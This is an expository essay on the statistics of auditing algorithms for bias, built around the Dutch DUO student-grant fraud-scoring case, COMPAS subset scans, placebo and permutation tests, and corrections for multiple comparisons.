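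Even these figures are too favourable to the method, because they are calculated as if the known disparities were a random sample of all those it might face. Large disparities are easier to establish and so more likely to be known. A method could recover every known disparity and still be poor at finding subtle ones.

### The Dutch student grants

From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch agency that pays student grants, known as DUO, used a simple scoring rule to look for fraud. Students living away from their parents could get a larger grant, and some claimed to have moved out when they hadn't. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula:

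risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depends on the type of education. It is 1.2 for basic vocational courses (levels 1 and 2), 1.1 for higher vocational courses (levels 3 and 4), 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R₂ depends on age and distance to the parents' address, and ranges from 5 for the oldest students living furthest away to 120 for the youngest living closest. R₃ is an adjustment based on registration records. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk.

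With no adjustment, a 21-year-old who lives three kilometres from their parents has an R₂ of 65. The rule, which does not use ethnicity, then gives them a score of 52 (medium risk) if they are at university but 78 (high risk) if they are on a basic vocational course.

The first public evidence of an ethnic pattern came from journalists. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023), the journalists approached 70 lawyers, 32 of whom shared information about 376 court cases over alleged grant fraud. In 367 of these cases, the student had a migration background. But these figures cover only people who went to court with a lawyer who answered the survey, and they can't show whether the scoring rule was responsible.

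Much better evidence became available in May 2024, when Statistics Netherlands supplied counts of grant recipients by origin. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation where several of Holstege's co-authors work, used them in its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) to examine each step of the process. In 2014, the rule rated students with a non-European migration background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. The former group made up 22.0% of recipients and 36.0% of those flagged. DUO's staff then chose whom to check by hand, which raised the ratio to 6.2.

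This pattern is unusually good for testing a method because anyone can verify it by counting. There is also reason to call it bias rather than only a disparity. DataGuidance reports that the Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for the risk factors, which rested on "experience and common sense".

### A clustering tool without data on ethnicity

Holstege and colleagues wanted to know whether an auditor with no ethnicity data could have found the problem. They adapted a clustering algorithm that Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya had devised for recommendation systems. It received each student's type of education, age band and distance band, and whether the rule had flagged the student as high risk. It then worked as follows:

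1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, pick the one in which the flags vary most (the highest standard deviation).
3. Split it in two with k-modes, a relative of K-means for categories. Each centre consists of the most common values in its cluster, and students join the centre with which they have the fewest mismatches.
4. Keep the split if both halves are above a minimum size and at least one half has a flag rate as high as that of the cluster before the split.
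5. Repeat until no cluster is left to try.

An algorithm that searches for differences will find some by chance. The researchers therefore built the clusters on 80% of the students and compared flag rates in the remaining 20%, with a correction for testing several clusters. They excluded 34,050 students whose risk the rule had recorded as unknown, usually because DUO had no address for the parents, which left 214,599 students from 2014.

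| Cluster | Students | Flagged as high risk | Estimated non-European background | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students, mostly far from their parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Students in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | Vocational students, closer to their parents |

The gap persisted among the students the researchers had set aside. The rule had flagged 49.5% of those in cluster 3 and 14.0% of the others, and the p-value was too small for the software to represent. The cluster treated worst also had by far the largest share of students with a non-European background, and the tool had found it without any data on background.

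### Why the Dutch hit was likely in advance

The tool had a big advantage because it received exactly the three characteristics that DUO's rule used. Apart from the registration adjustment, the rule gives everyone with the same education, age band and distance band the same score. Groups that differ in those characteristics will almost inevitably differ in how often the rule flags them.

The flags also had less influence on the clusters than the description suggests. Step 4 requires one half to have a flag rate at least as high as the original cluster's, which is always true because the original rate is a weighted average of the two halves' rates. Only the minimum size can block a split. The flags determine which cluster the algorithm tries to split next, but the audit let it try them all, so the order did not affect the final clusters. At most, the flags affected the choice of minimum size,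 for which the researchers compared four values. In effect, the tool grouped students by education, age and distance, and then compared flag rates.

Testing on held-out students couldn't reveal this problem. The three characteristics have only 160 combinations, and the tool puts everyone with the same combination in the same cluster, so the held-out students were nearly copies of the students used to build the clusters. With 42,920 held-out students, even small differences could also be statistically significant. Cluster 2's flag rate was less than two percentage points below everyone else's, but the difference had a p-value of about two in a million.

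The clusters differ mainly in education, and so do the ethnic groups. Algorithm Audit found that 63.3% of students on basic vocational courses had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% of students at university. Almost any grouping that separated vocational from university students would therefore have produced clusters with different ethnic shares, regardless of how the rule treated students.

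Suppose, for example, that DUO had flagged every student under 19 and nobody else. Students with a non-European background were older on average, so this rule would have flagged them less often than others. Yet the tool would probably have built much the same clusters. Cluster 3 has more than its share of students under 19, so it would still have had the highest flag rate, and 41% of its members would still have had a non-European background. The tool would therefore have appeared to find a bias against students with a non-European background, even though the rule flagged them less often. The denominator of the likelihood ratio could therefore be large here, which would make the hit weak evidence about ethnicity.

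Something similar happened with real data from 2019. Algorithm Audit found that, across all grant recipients that year, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely to get a high-risk rating as students of Dutch origin. Many of them had been born abroad and had parents with no known address, so the rule placed them in the unknown category. Holstege and colleagues again left that category out. Among the remaining 38,976 students, the tool found one cluster where 46% were flagged and an estimated 36% had a non-European background, and another where 17% were flagged and 14% had a non-European background. Leaving out the unscored students is defensible, since the rule did give higher risk to non-European students among those it scored. But an auditor without ethnicity data could not have known that this choice reversed the overall comparison.

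#### Estimated shares and unstable clusters

The researchers had no individual records of ethnicity, so they estimated each cluster's share from the published share for each combination of education, age and distance. The error is probably small, because every combination falls entirely within one cluster, but the statistics office rounded its counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups smaller than ten.

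A bigger limitation is that a cluster's ethnic share doesn't show which of its members the rule flagged. If the rule had flagged students within each cluster at the same rate regardless of background, the table would imply that it flagged about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of the rest, a ratio of 1.5. Combining the table with the finding that 36.0% of flagged students had a non-European background gives roughly 37% and 16%, a ratio of about 2.4. The three clusters therefore show the direction of the disparity but considerably understate its size.

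The tool is also less helpful about causes. R₂ is lowest for students aged 25 to 50 at every distance, but they are overrepresented in cluster 3, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the rule penalised them. The clusters also depend on the settings. In an earlier run on the same 214,599 students, with a minimum cluster size of 25,000, Algorithm Audit again obtained three clusters, and the rule had flagged 53% of the worst-treated one. But this cluster contained only students on higher vocational courses, so it excluded those on basic vocational courses, to whom the rule applied its harshest multiplier.

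Algorithm Audit describes the tool's output as a signal for experts to investigate. The Dutch case supports that modest use, because someone at DUO could have seen from the clusters that the rule disproportionately affected vocational students living near their parents, and asked who those students were.

### Looking where there should be nothing

To estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, researchers also need to run the method where they expect no bias and check whether it detects any. They call this a placebo test, by analogy with medicine.

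*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) reports two placebo tests of its method, the threshold test, using 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. The threshold test estimates how likely officers must think a driver is to have contraband before they search. The researchers replaced the driver's race with the day of the week, and then with the season. The estimated thresholds were similar from day to day, with largely overlapping margins of uncertainty, and differed only slightly between seasons. With race, the estimated thresholds were 15% for white drivers and 7% for Black drivers.

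This is reassuring, but two passed placebo tests are as weak statistically as four hits. If the method's false alarm rate is f, the chance of passing both is (1 − f)², assuming independence. Setting this to 0.05 gives f = 0.78, so passing both excludes only false alarm rates above 78%. A record of four hits out of four and two passed placebo tests is therefore compatible with a detection rate of 47% and a false alarm rate of 78%. At those rates, a report of bias would be evidence against bias. Few people would believe that of a sensible method, but their confidence would have to come from understanding how it works.

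Day and season are also fairly easy placebos. Drivers stopped on a Tuesday probably resemble those stopped on a Thursday, so even a method that mistakes differences between drivers for differences in treatment could pass the test. A harder placebo would compare groups that behave very differently but face the same standard, but in real records we can rarely be sure that such groups do face the same standard. Simoiu and colleagues note that officers might legitimately apply slightly different standards over the week or year, so a small difference by day wouldn't have been a clear false alarm.

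Simulated data remove this uncertainty. Holstege and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 people in five groups that received the same treatment on average. The tool still found substantial differences when they were measured on the data used to build the clusters. On held-out data the differences disappeared, and with the correction for testing several clusters, the false alarm rate stayed within the intended 5%.

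Another of their simulations is less reassuring for the grant audit. They simulated a true outcome that was equally common in every group, trained a model to predict it, and applied the tool to the model's predictions. An ordinary significance test often reported differences between clusters. The model had no real pattern to learn, but its predictions still varied with people's features, and so did the clusters. The false alarms disappeared when the researchers used a permutation test, which shuffles the outcomes many times to see how large the differences become when features and outcomes are unrelated.

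The grant audit also applied an ordinary test to predictions, in this case DUO's risk ratings. Students in different clusters received different ratings, so demographic parity between clusters failed. An ordinary test can establish that, but it can't show that the difference reflects anything about fraud. The researchers used the ratings because DUO had true outcomes for only 3,179 students.

### The circularity objection

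Known patterns usually come from earlier studies, so they depend on the methods those studies used. If earlier researchers established a gap between judges by comparing grant rates, a new comparison of grant rates will almost certainly find the gap again, including any part of it that comes from differences in caseloads. The new method will look reliable because it shares the old one's flaw. A method that allowed for caseloads might correctly report a smaller gap, or none, and would then fail the check.

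In the police study's data from Raleigh, searches of Black drivers found contraband 16% of the time and searches of white drivers 13%. An outcome test, which compares such success rates, would suggest that officers searched white drivers on weaker suspicion. Simoiu and colleagues gave three reasons for doubting that result, and one was that it conflicted with past research on traffic stops. It's reasonable to require stronger evidence for a surprising finding. But if past research was wrong, or if Raleigh really was different, researchers who reasoned this way would discard a correct result.

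Another of their reasons can be checked in the records without trusting earlier studies of bias, so it avoids the circularity. In Raleigh, searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of Black drivers, and such searches succeed unusually often. This could raise the success rate for Black drivers even if officers applied a lower standard when deciding to search them.

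Cronbach and Meehl agreed that the standard used to judge a test is sometimes no more valid than the test itself, but replied that a flawed standard can still be a good place to start. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold. Thermometers then proved better than touch: different observers got the same reading, samples of one material melted at nearly the same temperature, and the pressure of a gas rose almost linearly with the reading. After that, people trusted the thermometer even when its reading didn't match what they felt.

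The case for trusting thermometers stopped being circular once they succeeded at things that touch had never established. A method for detecting bias needs the same kind of success. Agreement with earlier studies is a reason to keep testing it, but successful predictions are more convincing when those studies didn't supply them and they could easily have failed. Cronbach and Meehl add that successes of very different kinds count for more than repeated successes of one kind.

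The Dutch grants offer at least two such predictions, one of which concerns age. The age factor tended to lower the scores of students with a non-European background, although most people who knew about the scandal would guess that every part of the rule worked against them. A method that can separate the effects of the three factors should find this, unlike one that only reproduces what people expect.

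The other concerns a change of policy. After the journalists' reports in 2023, the education minister abandoned the risk profiles and DUO was to choose students for checks at random, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. If the selection is random, every student has the same chance of being checked. A working method should therefore find an ethnic disparity in the selections made before the change and none, beyond chance, in those made after it. That expectation follows from how DUO picks the students, so it would hold even if every earlier study of bias were wrong. Few institutions make such a clean switch, and the circularity objection is much harder to answer without a similar change to test against.

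## Finding disparities that nobody named in advance

Journalists had already reported an ethnic pattern in the Dutch grant checks, so the auditors knew what their clustering tool ought to find. When no one suspects a disparity, auditors have no expected result to check a tool against. An algorithm might treat men and women equally on average, and young and old people equally on average, yet treat young women worse than anyone else. An auditor who compares people only by sex or only by age will miss this.

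Checking every subgroup for a disparity can require a great many tests. Suppose each record has ten yes/no attributes. For each attribute, a subgroup's description can require a yes, require a no or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 descriptions. One of them ignores every attribute and covers the whole population, leaving 59,048 subgroups. If a researcher tests each one at the usual 5% level and the algorithm treats none of them differently, about 2,950 will look significant by chance. A search method therefore has to search the subgroups quickly and then establish that the strongest disparity it finds is not just due to chance.

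### Subset scanning

*Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) addresses both problems with a method called a bias scan. The scan examines software that predicts each person's probability of some outcome, and searches for the subgroup whose actual outcomes differ most from the predictions. The paper's main example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

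A subgroup here means a choice of one or more values for each feature, such as "under 25 or over 45, either sex, charged with a misdemeanour". Four features with five values each already allow (2⁵ − 1)⁴ = 923,521 subgroups. The scan gives each subgroup S this score:

score(S) = max over q of [ log(q) Σ yᵢ − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ) ]

Both sums run over the people in S. The outcome yᵢ is 1 if person i reoffended and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the predicted probability. The number q is the true odds of reoffending divided by the predicted odds, so a q of 2 means the true odds are twice the predicted odds. The expression in brackets is a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the outcomes fit the predicted odds multiplied by q than the predicted odds themselves. The scan uses whichever q fits best. To find people whose risk the software underestimates, the scan searches only values of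 q above 1.

If the software gives each of 100 defendants a 50% risk of reoffending and 60 of them reoffend, the best q is 1.5 and the score is 2.0. If there are 1,000 defendants and 600 reoffend, the score is 20. A subgroup can therefore score highly because its predictions are badly wrong or because it contains many people.

The scan improves the subgroup one feature at a time, so it doesn't have to score every possible subgroup. In an invented example, the software predicts a 50% risk of reoffending for everyone in four age bands of 100 people each. In band A, 70 people reoffend, compared with 60 in B, 52 in C and 40 in D.

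| Bands included | People | Reoffended | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70 | 8.2 |
| A and B | 200 | 130 | 9.1 |
| A, B and C | 300 | 182 | 6.9 |
| All four | 400 | 222 | 2.4 |

Four bands can combine in 15 ways, but the scan can ignore the combinations missing from the table. For any fixed q, the score is a sum of one term per band, so the best set contains every band with a positive term. As q rises from 1, a band's term stays positive up to some limit and is negative after that. If a band is in the best set, every band with a higher limit is too. The scan therefore only needs to score the band with the highest limit, the top two and so on. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) uses the same kind of search and gives a more cautious general upper bound of 2n − 1 sets for a feature with n values, or 7 of the 15 here.

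The full search goes like this:

1. Start with all values of every feature, which includes everyone.
2. Pick a feature at random and find its best set of values, leaving the restrictions on the other features as they are.
3. Do the same for the other features, and continue until no change to any single feature raises the score.
4. Start again from a random subgroup, many times over, and keep the best result.

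Step 4, which Boxer and colleagues include, is there because the search can get stuck on a subgroup whose score no change to a single feature would improve, even though a quite different subgroup would score higher.

Every dataset has a highest-scoring subgroup, so a high score alone does not show that the software is biased. Zhang and Neill therefore simulate outcomes on the assumption that the software's predictions are correct, so a person with a predicted risk of 30% has a 30% chance of reoffending in each simulation. They run the whole search on each simulated dataset and record the top score. The real result is significant at the 5% level if its score is higher than 95% of the simulated top scores. Because the simulated data go through the same search, the comparison allows for the number of subgroups.

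#### What the scans found in COMPAS

Zhang and Neill applied the scan to records of 6,172 defendants. After the first round they corrected the predictions for the number of prior offences, then scanned again.

| Subgroup | Defendants | Predicted to reoffend | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than five prior offences | 1,215 | 60% | 72% |
| No prior offences | 2,085 | 38% | 29% |
| Men under 25 | 1,101 | 50% | 60% |
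| Women charged with misdemeanours, with a COMPAS score of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 | 202 | 38% | 21% |

The last row is the least convincing. It's hard to think of a reason why the software would overestimate women's risk at scores of 3 and 6 but not at 4 and 5. The gap for women may be real, but the odd list of scores suggests that the search also fitted some noise. (Its p-value was 0.035, compared with less than 0.005 for the young men.)

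This scan compares a subgroup's predictions with the same subgroup's outcomes, so it can miss a gap between, say, Black women and other women. Boxer and colleagues designed a conditional version to find such gaps. The auditor chooses a protected group and trains a model on everyone else, giving more weight to people who resemble that group. The model estimates what would happen to each member of the protected group if membership made no difference. The scan then searches for the subgroup whose results differ most from those estimates.

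In the COMPAS data, the conditional scan singled out Black men among defendants who did not reoffend. The software had rated 44% of these men as high-risk, compared with 19% of other men. The figures for Black defendants of both sexes and for all other defendants were 42% and 20%, so the scan had found a slightly larger version of a disparity that the news organisation ProPublica made famous in 2016. A less predictable result was that men aged 25 or over with up to five prior offences reoffended less often than younger men with similar histories and risk scores, although the predictions were about equally accurate for older and younger defendants overall.

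Both versions need recorded outcomes, which refugee decisions lack. An auditor could instead treat the judge's ruling as the outcome and compare it with the grant rate expected from the recorded features of the case. The scan would then find departures from average practice, but not a bias that all judges share.

### Failures and associations in images

Photographs and free text have no ready-made list of features, so researchers look for groups in other ways. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods for finding "error slices", sets of similar cases on which a model keeps failing. For example, a skin-cancer classifier might do badly on dark skin. GEORGE clusters the model's internal representations of the images, and Spotlight looks for dense regions with many errors. Domino works in a space shared by images and text, so it can also suggest a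 description of the slice. Konforti and colleagues warn that some slices are only noise. They rank slices higher if the members resemble one another and the model makes the same mistake on them.

Researchers can compare these methods on artificial slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses 886 such settings and usually ranks its own method first, followed by Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot. Real data don't allow this check because, as *HiBug2* (2025) puts it, "Error slices have no ground truths." Even with known slices, the score depends on what counts as a match. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that a method may split a true slice or merge two. If the true slice is "dark skin" and a method reports dark-skinned men and dark-skinned women separately, that could count as two successes or none. The number of slices can also exceed the number of faults. In a *HiBug2* experiment,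 repairing one slice also improved the model on overlapping slices.

Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, looked for gender patterns in the labels that software attaches to photographs. They used Open Images, a public collection with nearly 20,000 possible labels, and measured how closely each label goes with the labels "woman" and "man". Their preferred measure is normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI). For an identity label x and another label y:

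PMI(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

nPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / (−ln p(x, y))

Here p(x, y) is the share of images with both labels. PMI is zero if the labels appear together exactly as often as chance predicts. A label's gender gap is its nPMI with "woman" minus its nPMI with "man". (The formula in the paper's appendix lacks the minus sign, which would reverse every gap.)

The normalisation matters for rare labels. Suppose that in a set of a million images, 100,000 show a woman and another 100,000 show a man. A rare label appears on 20 images of women and one image of a man, and a common label appears on 20,000 images of women and 1,000 images of men. The plain PMI gap is the same for both labels because the ratio is 20 to 1 in each case, even though the rare label's gap depends on a single photograph of a man. The nPMI gap is 0.26 for the rare label and 0.68 for the common one.

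The choice of measure greatly affected which labels ranked as most skewed. When Aka and colleagues ranked labels by the difference in percentages, the 15 most skewed towards women were nearly all common, such as "Beauty", "Happiness" and "Fashion". Plain PMI ranked rare labels highly, such as "Treggings" (126 images). The nPMI list included both common labels, such as "Long Hair" (56,832 images) and "Lipstick" (8,688), and rare ones, such as the hairstyle "Dido Flip" (140). Two of the ten measures they tried shared only seven of their top 100 labels.

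The method can't show which of these disparities are bias. Women in the photographs may really wear lipstick more often. The gap for "Happiness" is more worrying because the software might label the same expression differently on a man and a woman, but more of the women may simply have been smiling. The normalisation reduces the influence of rare labels but doesn't test whether any particular gap is due to chance.

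### Correcting for thousands of comparisons

The oldest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 59,048 subgroups, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.00000085. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it makes real differences much harder to detect. If an auditor expects 50 refusals in a group of 100 people, an ordinary test would flag the group at about 60 refusals, and the corrected test at about 75.

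Auditors who can tolerate some false alarms may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and flags the first k groups. Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.30. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags four groups, whereas Bonferroni's correction would flag one.

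The basic procedure is easiest to justify when the groups don't overlap, as with the 26 separate groups simulated in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026). The groups in a subgroup search do overlap, since "women" includes "young women", which includes "young women in Toronto". This overlap can make the tests dependent on each other, and the basic procedure's guarantee doesn't cover every kind of dependence.

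Permuting the maximum score handles overlapping groups better than Bonferroni's correction does. Hundreds or thousands of times, the researcher shuffles the group labels among people, repeats the entire search and records the highest score. A finding from the original data must beat 95% of those maximum scores. Overlapping groups' scores tend to rise and fall together, so the threshold is usually lower than Bonferroni's. Boxer and colleagues use this method because they think Bonferroni's correction would dramatically reduce their scan's ability to detect bias. Permutation takes more computing time, since every shuffle requires a new search.

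A simpler safeguard is to search one part of the data and test the result on the rest, as the Dutch auditors did. This also guards against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results, which *meval* (2025) compares to p-hacking. When Zhang and Neill searched half of each of several datasets and tested the biases they found on the other half, the biases kept their direction but shrank. This is normal because a search favours groups in which chance has exaggerated the difference, and chance is unlikely to exaggerate it as much in new data.

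None of these corrections helps with very small groups. If half of all applicants are refused, the chance that all four members of a group are refused is 1 in 16, or 6.25%, so a one-sided test at the usual 5% level could never flag that group. With Bonferroni's correction for 59,048 subgroups, even a group with no successful applicants would need at least 21 members to be flagged. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits for different group sizes and refusal rates. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a disparity that exceeds what sampling noise could explain, but acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group may then count as zero. An auditor should report such groups as untested, because a test with too little data is not evidence that no disparity exists, a point *KAISEN* (2026) emphasizes in its procedure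 for medical software.

### Why summaries exaggerate disparity

Instead of testing each group, an auditor may want one number for how much treatment varies across all of them. Common choices are the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups and the variance of the groups' rates. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that such summaries are too high on average, because random variation makes groups look different even when they aren't. For the variance, they give the exact size of the error:

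expected measured variance = true variance + (1/K) Σₖ σₖ²

K is the number of groups and σₖ² is the sampling variance of group k's rate. If a model is 80% accurate for each of 100 groups of 50 people, the true variance between groups is zero, but each σₖ² is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. The measured accuracy of the best and worst groups would typically differ by nearly 30 points because of sampling error alone.

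The error also distorts comparisons between attributes. If an auditor divides the same people into 15 equal age groups and then into 40 equal language groups, each language group is smaller, so its rate is noisier. The model's rates will then appear to vary more by language than by age, even if the true variation is identical.

Lum and colleagues correct the variance by subtracting the average estimated noise. If group k has nₖ members and an observed rate of Yₖ, then:

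corrected variance = measured variance − (1/K) Σₖ Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ

They set the result to zero if it comes out negative. To get a margin of uncertainty, statisticians often use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data and recalculates the result each time. But resampling adds a second layer of noise on top of the first. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much from each bootstrap sample, replacing each group's noise term with

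2Yₖ*(1 − Yₖ*)/nₖ − Yₖ*(1 − Yₖ*)/nₖ²

where Yₖ* is the group's rate in that sample.

In simulations of 100 equal-sized groups that really differed, the 95% intervals contained the true variance 15.4% of the time without correction, 67.6% with the single correction and 94.9% with this "double correction". When the groups were identical, the uncorrected and singly corrected intervals never contained the true value in 1,000 attempts.

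The correction changed the conclusion on a well-known dataset of American incomes. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 and compared how often it correctly identified high earners in each group, the rate used to assess equal opportunity. Without correction, this rate seemed to vary clearly by race and by age. With the double correction, the intervals for both race and age included zero. The smallest age group was only 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people.

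### Search methods compared in 2026

In *FairTree*, Debelak (2026) compared a new method of the same name with SliceLine, an existing tool that searches for groups with unusually large prediction errors. FairTree sorts people by a characteristic such as age and keeps a running total of how far each person's prediction error is above or below the average. If the characteristic is irrelevant, the total should stay near zero, so a total that moves far from zero suggests a difference. Debelak simulated software that grades essays from 1 to 4, with five yes/no characteristics for each writer. In some simulations, the average error differed by 0.2 points between two equal groups, and in others no group differed. The table shows how often each method flagged a disparity in 1,000 simulations.

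| Essays | FairTree, no difference | FairTree, real difference | SliceLine, no difference | SliceLine, real difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 11.1% | 94.3% | 94.7% |
| 200 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| 500 | 3.1% | 93.5% | 25.6% | 33.9% |
| 1,000 | 4.6% | 100% | 3.2% | 13.8% |

These SliceLine results use a threshold that Debelak chose to make the method more sensitive. With the default setting, SliceLine found nothing in any simulation. At 100 essays, the more sensitive version flagged a difference almost equally often whether or not one existed (a likelihood ratio of about 1.004), so a flag is practically no evidence of a real difference.

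FairTree also missed some disparities and failed to identify the cause of others. When the affected group made up only 50 of a sample of 500, it detected a difference of 0.25 points 31.5% of the time. In another simulation, the software marked essays on one topic unfairly, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree always flagged something, but it identified the topic as the cause in only 66% of the samples.

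Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, found a different source of false alarms. They studied whether language models, when rating the personality and mental health of fictional Indian people, treat some combinations of identities in ways that the separate identities don't explain. Many audits flag a combination if its ratings are further from a reference group's than those of either identity alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If these effects simply add, a Muslim woman's ratings are √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference group's, so the rule flags the combination even though it has no effect beyond those of the separate identities.

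Shuffling the identities doesn't solve this, because it removes the separate effects of being a woman and being Muslim as well as any special effect of the combination. A significant result therefore shows only that identity matters in some way. Rahul and colleagues instead fit a model in which the separate effects add up, keep its predictions, and randomly reverse the signs of the differences between those predictions and the data. This removes only the special effects of combinations and keeps the separate ones. Their method then flags combinations whose results are unusually far from the sum of the separate effects.

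The researchers compared the two approaches on 150 artificial datasets with 738 combinations each and no special effects. The common rule with ordinary shuffling raised 66.1 false flags per dataset, and the new method raised 0.09. When the researchers added effects of known size, the new method recovered 84% of them, while the common rule recovered 32% even with the improved test. Rounding the answers to a questionnaire scale made every method worse. The new method then raised at least one false flag in 20% of datasets, and the published alternatives did so in 73% to 100%.

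A search can also miss a disparity because it looks for the wrong thing. In *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, Xu and Vreeken (2026) compared a standard tool, PySubgroup, with their own method, DiffSub, on COVID-19 patients at two New York hospitals. PySubgroup searches for people who differ from the rest of the population. It found that patients under 74 without certain heart and vascular diseases died less often, but the death rates of men and women in that subgroup differed little. DiffSub searches for subgroups in which two groups, here men and women, differ from each other. It found that men died considerably more often than women among diabetic patients who were not Black and had neither hypertension nor cerebrovascular disease. This subgroup's overall death rate was unremarkable, so a search for unusual death rates would have missed it.

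In each of these comparisons, the researchers tested a method of their own on the kind of effect they had designed it to find, so the rankings may not hold for other kinds. The false alarm rates are more useful, because a method that flags differences where there are none will probably also raise false alarms in a real audit.

### Telling a discovery from an error

When Rahul and colleagues examined 13 real language models, their method flagged an average of 22 combinations per model and the old rule flagged 52. Both methods flagged only about nine of the same combinations. A combination that only one method flags may be a real disparity that the other missed, or it may be a false positive.

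New data can rule out chance as the explanation for a finding. The researchers' three most consistent findings all combined gender identity with sexual orientation. They questioned five of the models again about 5,000 new fictional people, and all three findings recurred in every model when they analysed the individual answers. When they used summary scores instead, one of the three did not recur in one model. Collecting new data was easy because anyone can put more questions to a language model. An auditor of human decisions has to wait for new cases or set aside old ones, and holding back half the data increases the margin of error in the search by about 40%. New data can't rule out a systematic problem, such as a lasting difference in caseloads between cities, because the same problem will affect them too.

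A second method can use the same records, so it requires more extra expertise than extra data. Two other methods also flagged the three main combinations, in at least 12 of the 13 models. But in the simulations with rounded answers, at most 28% of those methods' flags were correct, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it first seems. A second method's failure to find a pattern may also be weak evidence that the pattern is absent. For example, the old rule can't flag a combination whose ratings are closer to the average than those of one of its parts, however large the special effect.

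Sometimes a researcher can change the identity directly. Rahul and colleagues changed the identity labels of the same fictional people and kept everything else the same. The effect of combining gender identity with sexual orientation appeared in all 13 models. An effect of combining caste with class, which the original search had too little data to test, appeared in 12. However, the direction of the effects depended on the wording of the questions, so the experiment doesn't establish who is worse off in general. Checking human decision-makers this way requires something like the fictitious résumés that economists send to employers, which is slow and impossible in most courts.

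Experts can recognise explanations for a gap that no statistical test would reveal, such as a coding error or a legal rule. Xu and Vreeken compared their COVID-19 result with earlier clinical studies, and describe the subgroups they find as hypotheses that need outside validation or expert confirmation. Expert time is expensive, so it makes sense to reserve it for patterns that have already survived a test on held-out data. Experts can also explain a pattern too readily, or dismiss one because it's unfamiliar. An auditor could guard against this by mixing the real findings with the top-scoring subgroups from shuffled data, without telling the reviewers which are which. If the reviewers find the fake patterns just as plausible, their approval of the real ones shouldn't count for much.

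## What agreement between methods can show

When a second method flags the same disparity as the first, an auditor has more reason to think the disparity is real. The agreement is weaker evidence if the two methods often make the same mistakes, and auditors can rarely observe directly how often they do.

### How much a second positive result adds

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a court is biased against women. The auditor's method detects 80% of biased courts and wrongly flags 20% of unbiased ones. Out of 1,000 courts like this one, 300 would be biased. The method would flag 240 of them, along with 140 of the 700 unbiased courts. If it flags this court, the probability of bias rises from 30% to 63% (240 out of 380).

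A second, equally accurate method then flags the court too. If the two methods are conditionally independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated among biased courts and among unbiased ones, the second method flags 80% of the 240 biased courts (192) and 20% of the 140 unbiased ones (28). The probability that the court is biased then rises from 63% to 87%. But if the second method repeats the first one's errors, it flags the same 380 courts and the probability stays at 63%.

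The likelihood ratio of the second result has to take the first one into account:

Pr(second flags | biased, first flagged) / Pr(second flags | unbiased, first flagged)

This ratio is 80% / 20% = 4 for independent methods and 1 for exact copies. Many real pairs probably fall in between. If the second method copies the first method's result for a random half of the courts and assesses the rest independently, the ratio is 90% / 60% = 1.5. The table shows the probability of bias after each combination of results.

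| Second method | Both flag the court | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 87% | 30% | 2.6% |
| Copies half of its verdicts | 72% | 30% | 6.7% |
| Copies all of its verdicts | 63% | Never happens | 9.7% |

Two good methods should often agree even if they are conditionally independent, because both respond to the same bias. Conditional independence fails when a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from the other more likely, or when both tend to miss the same biased courts.

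### Cohen's kappa

Researchers often summarise agreement with Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two methods give the same verdict, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave positive verdicts at random, at its own overall rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative when agreement is below chance.

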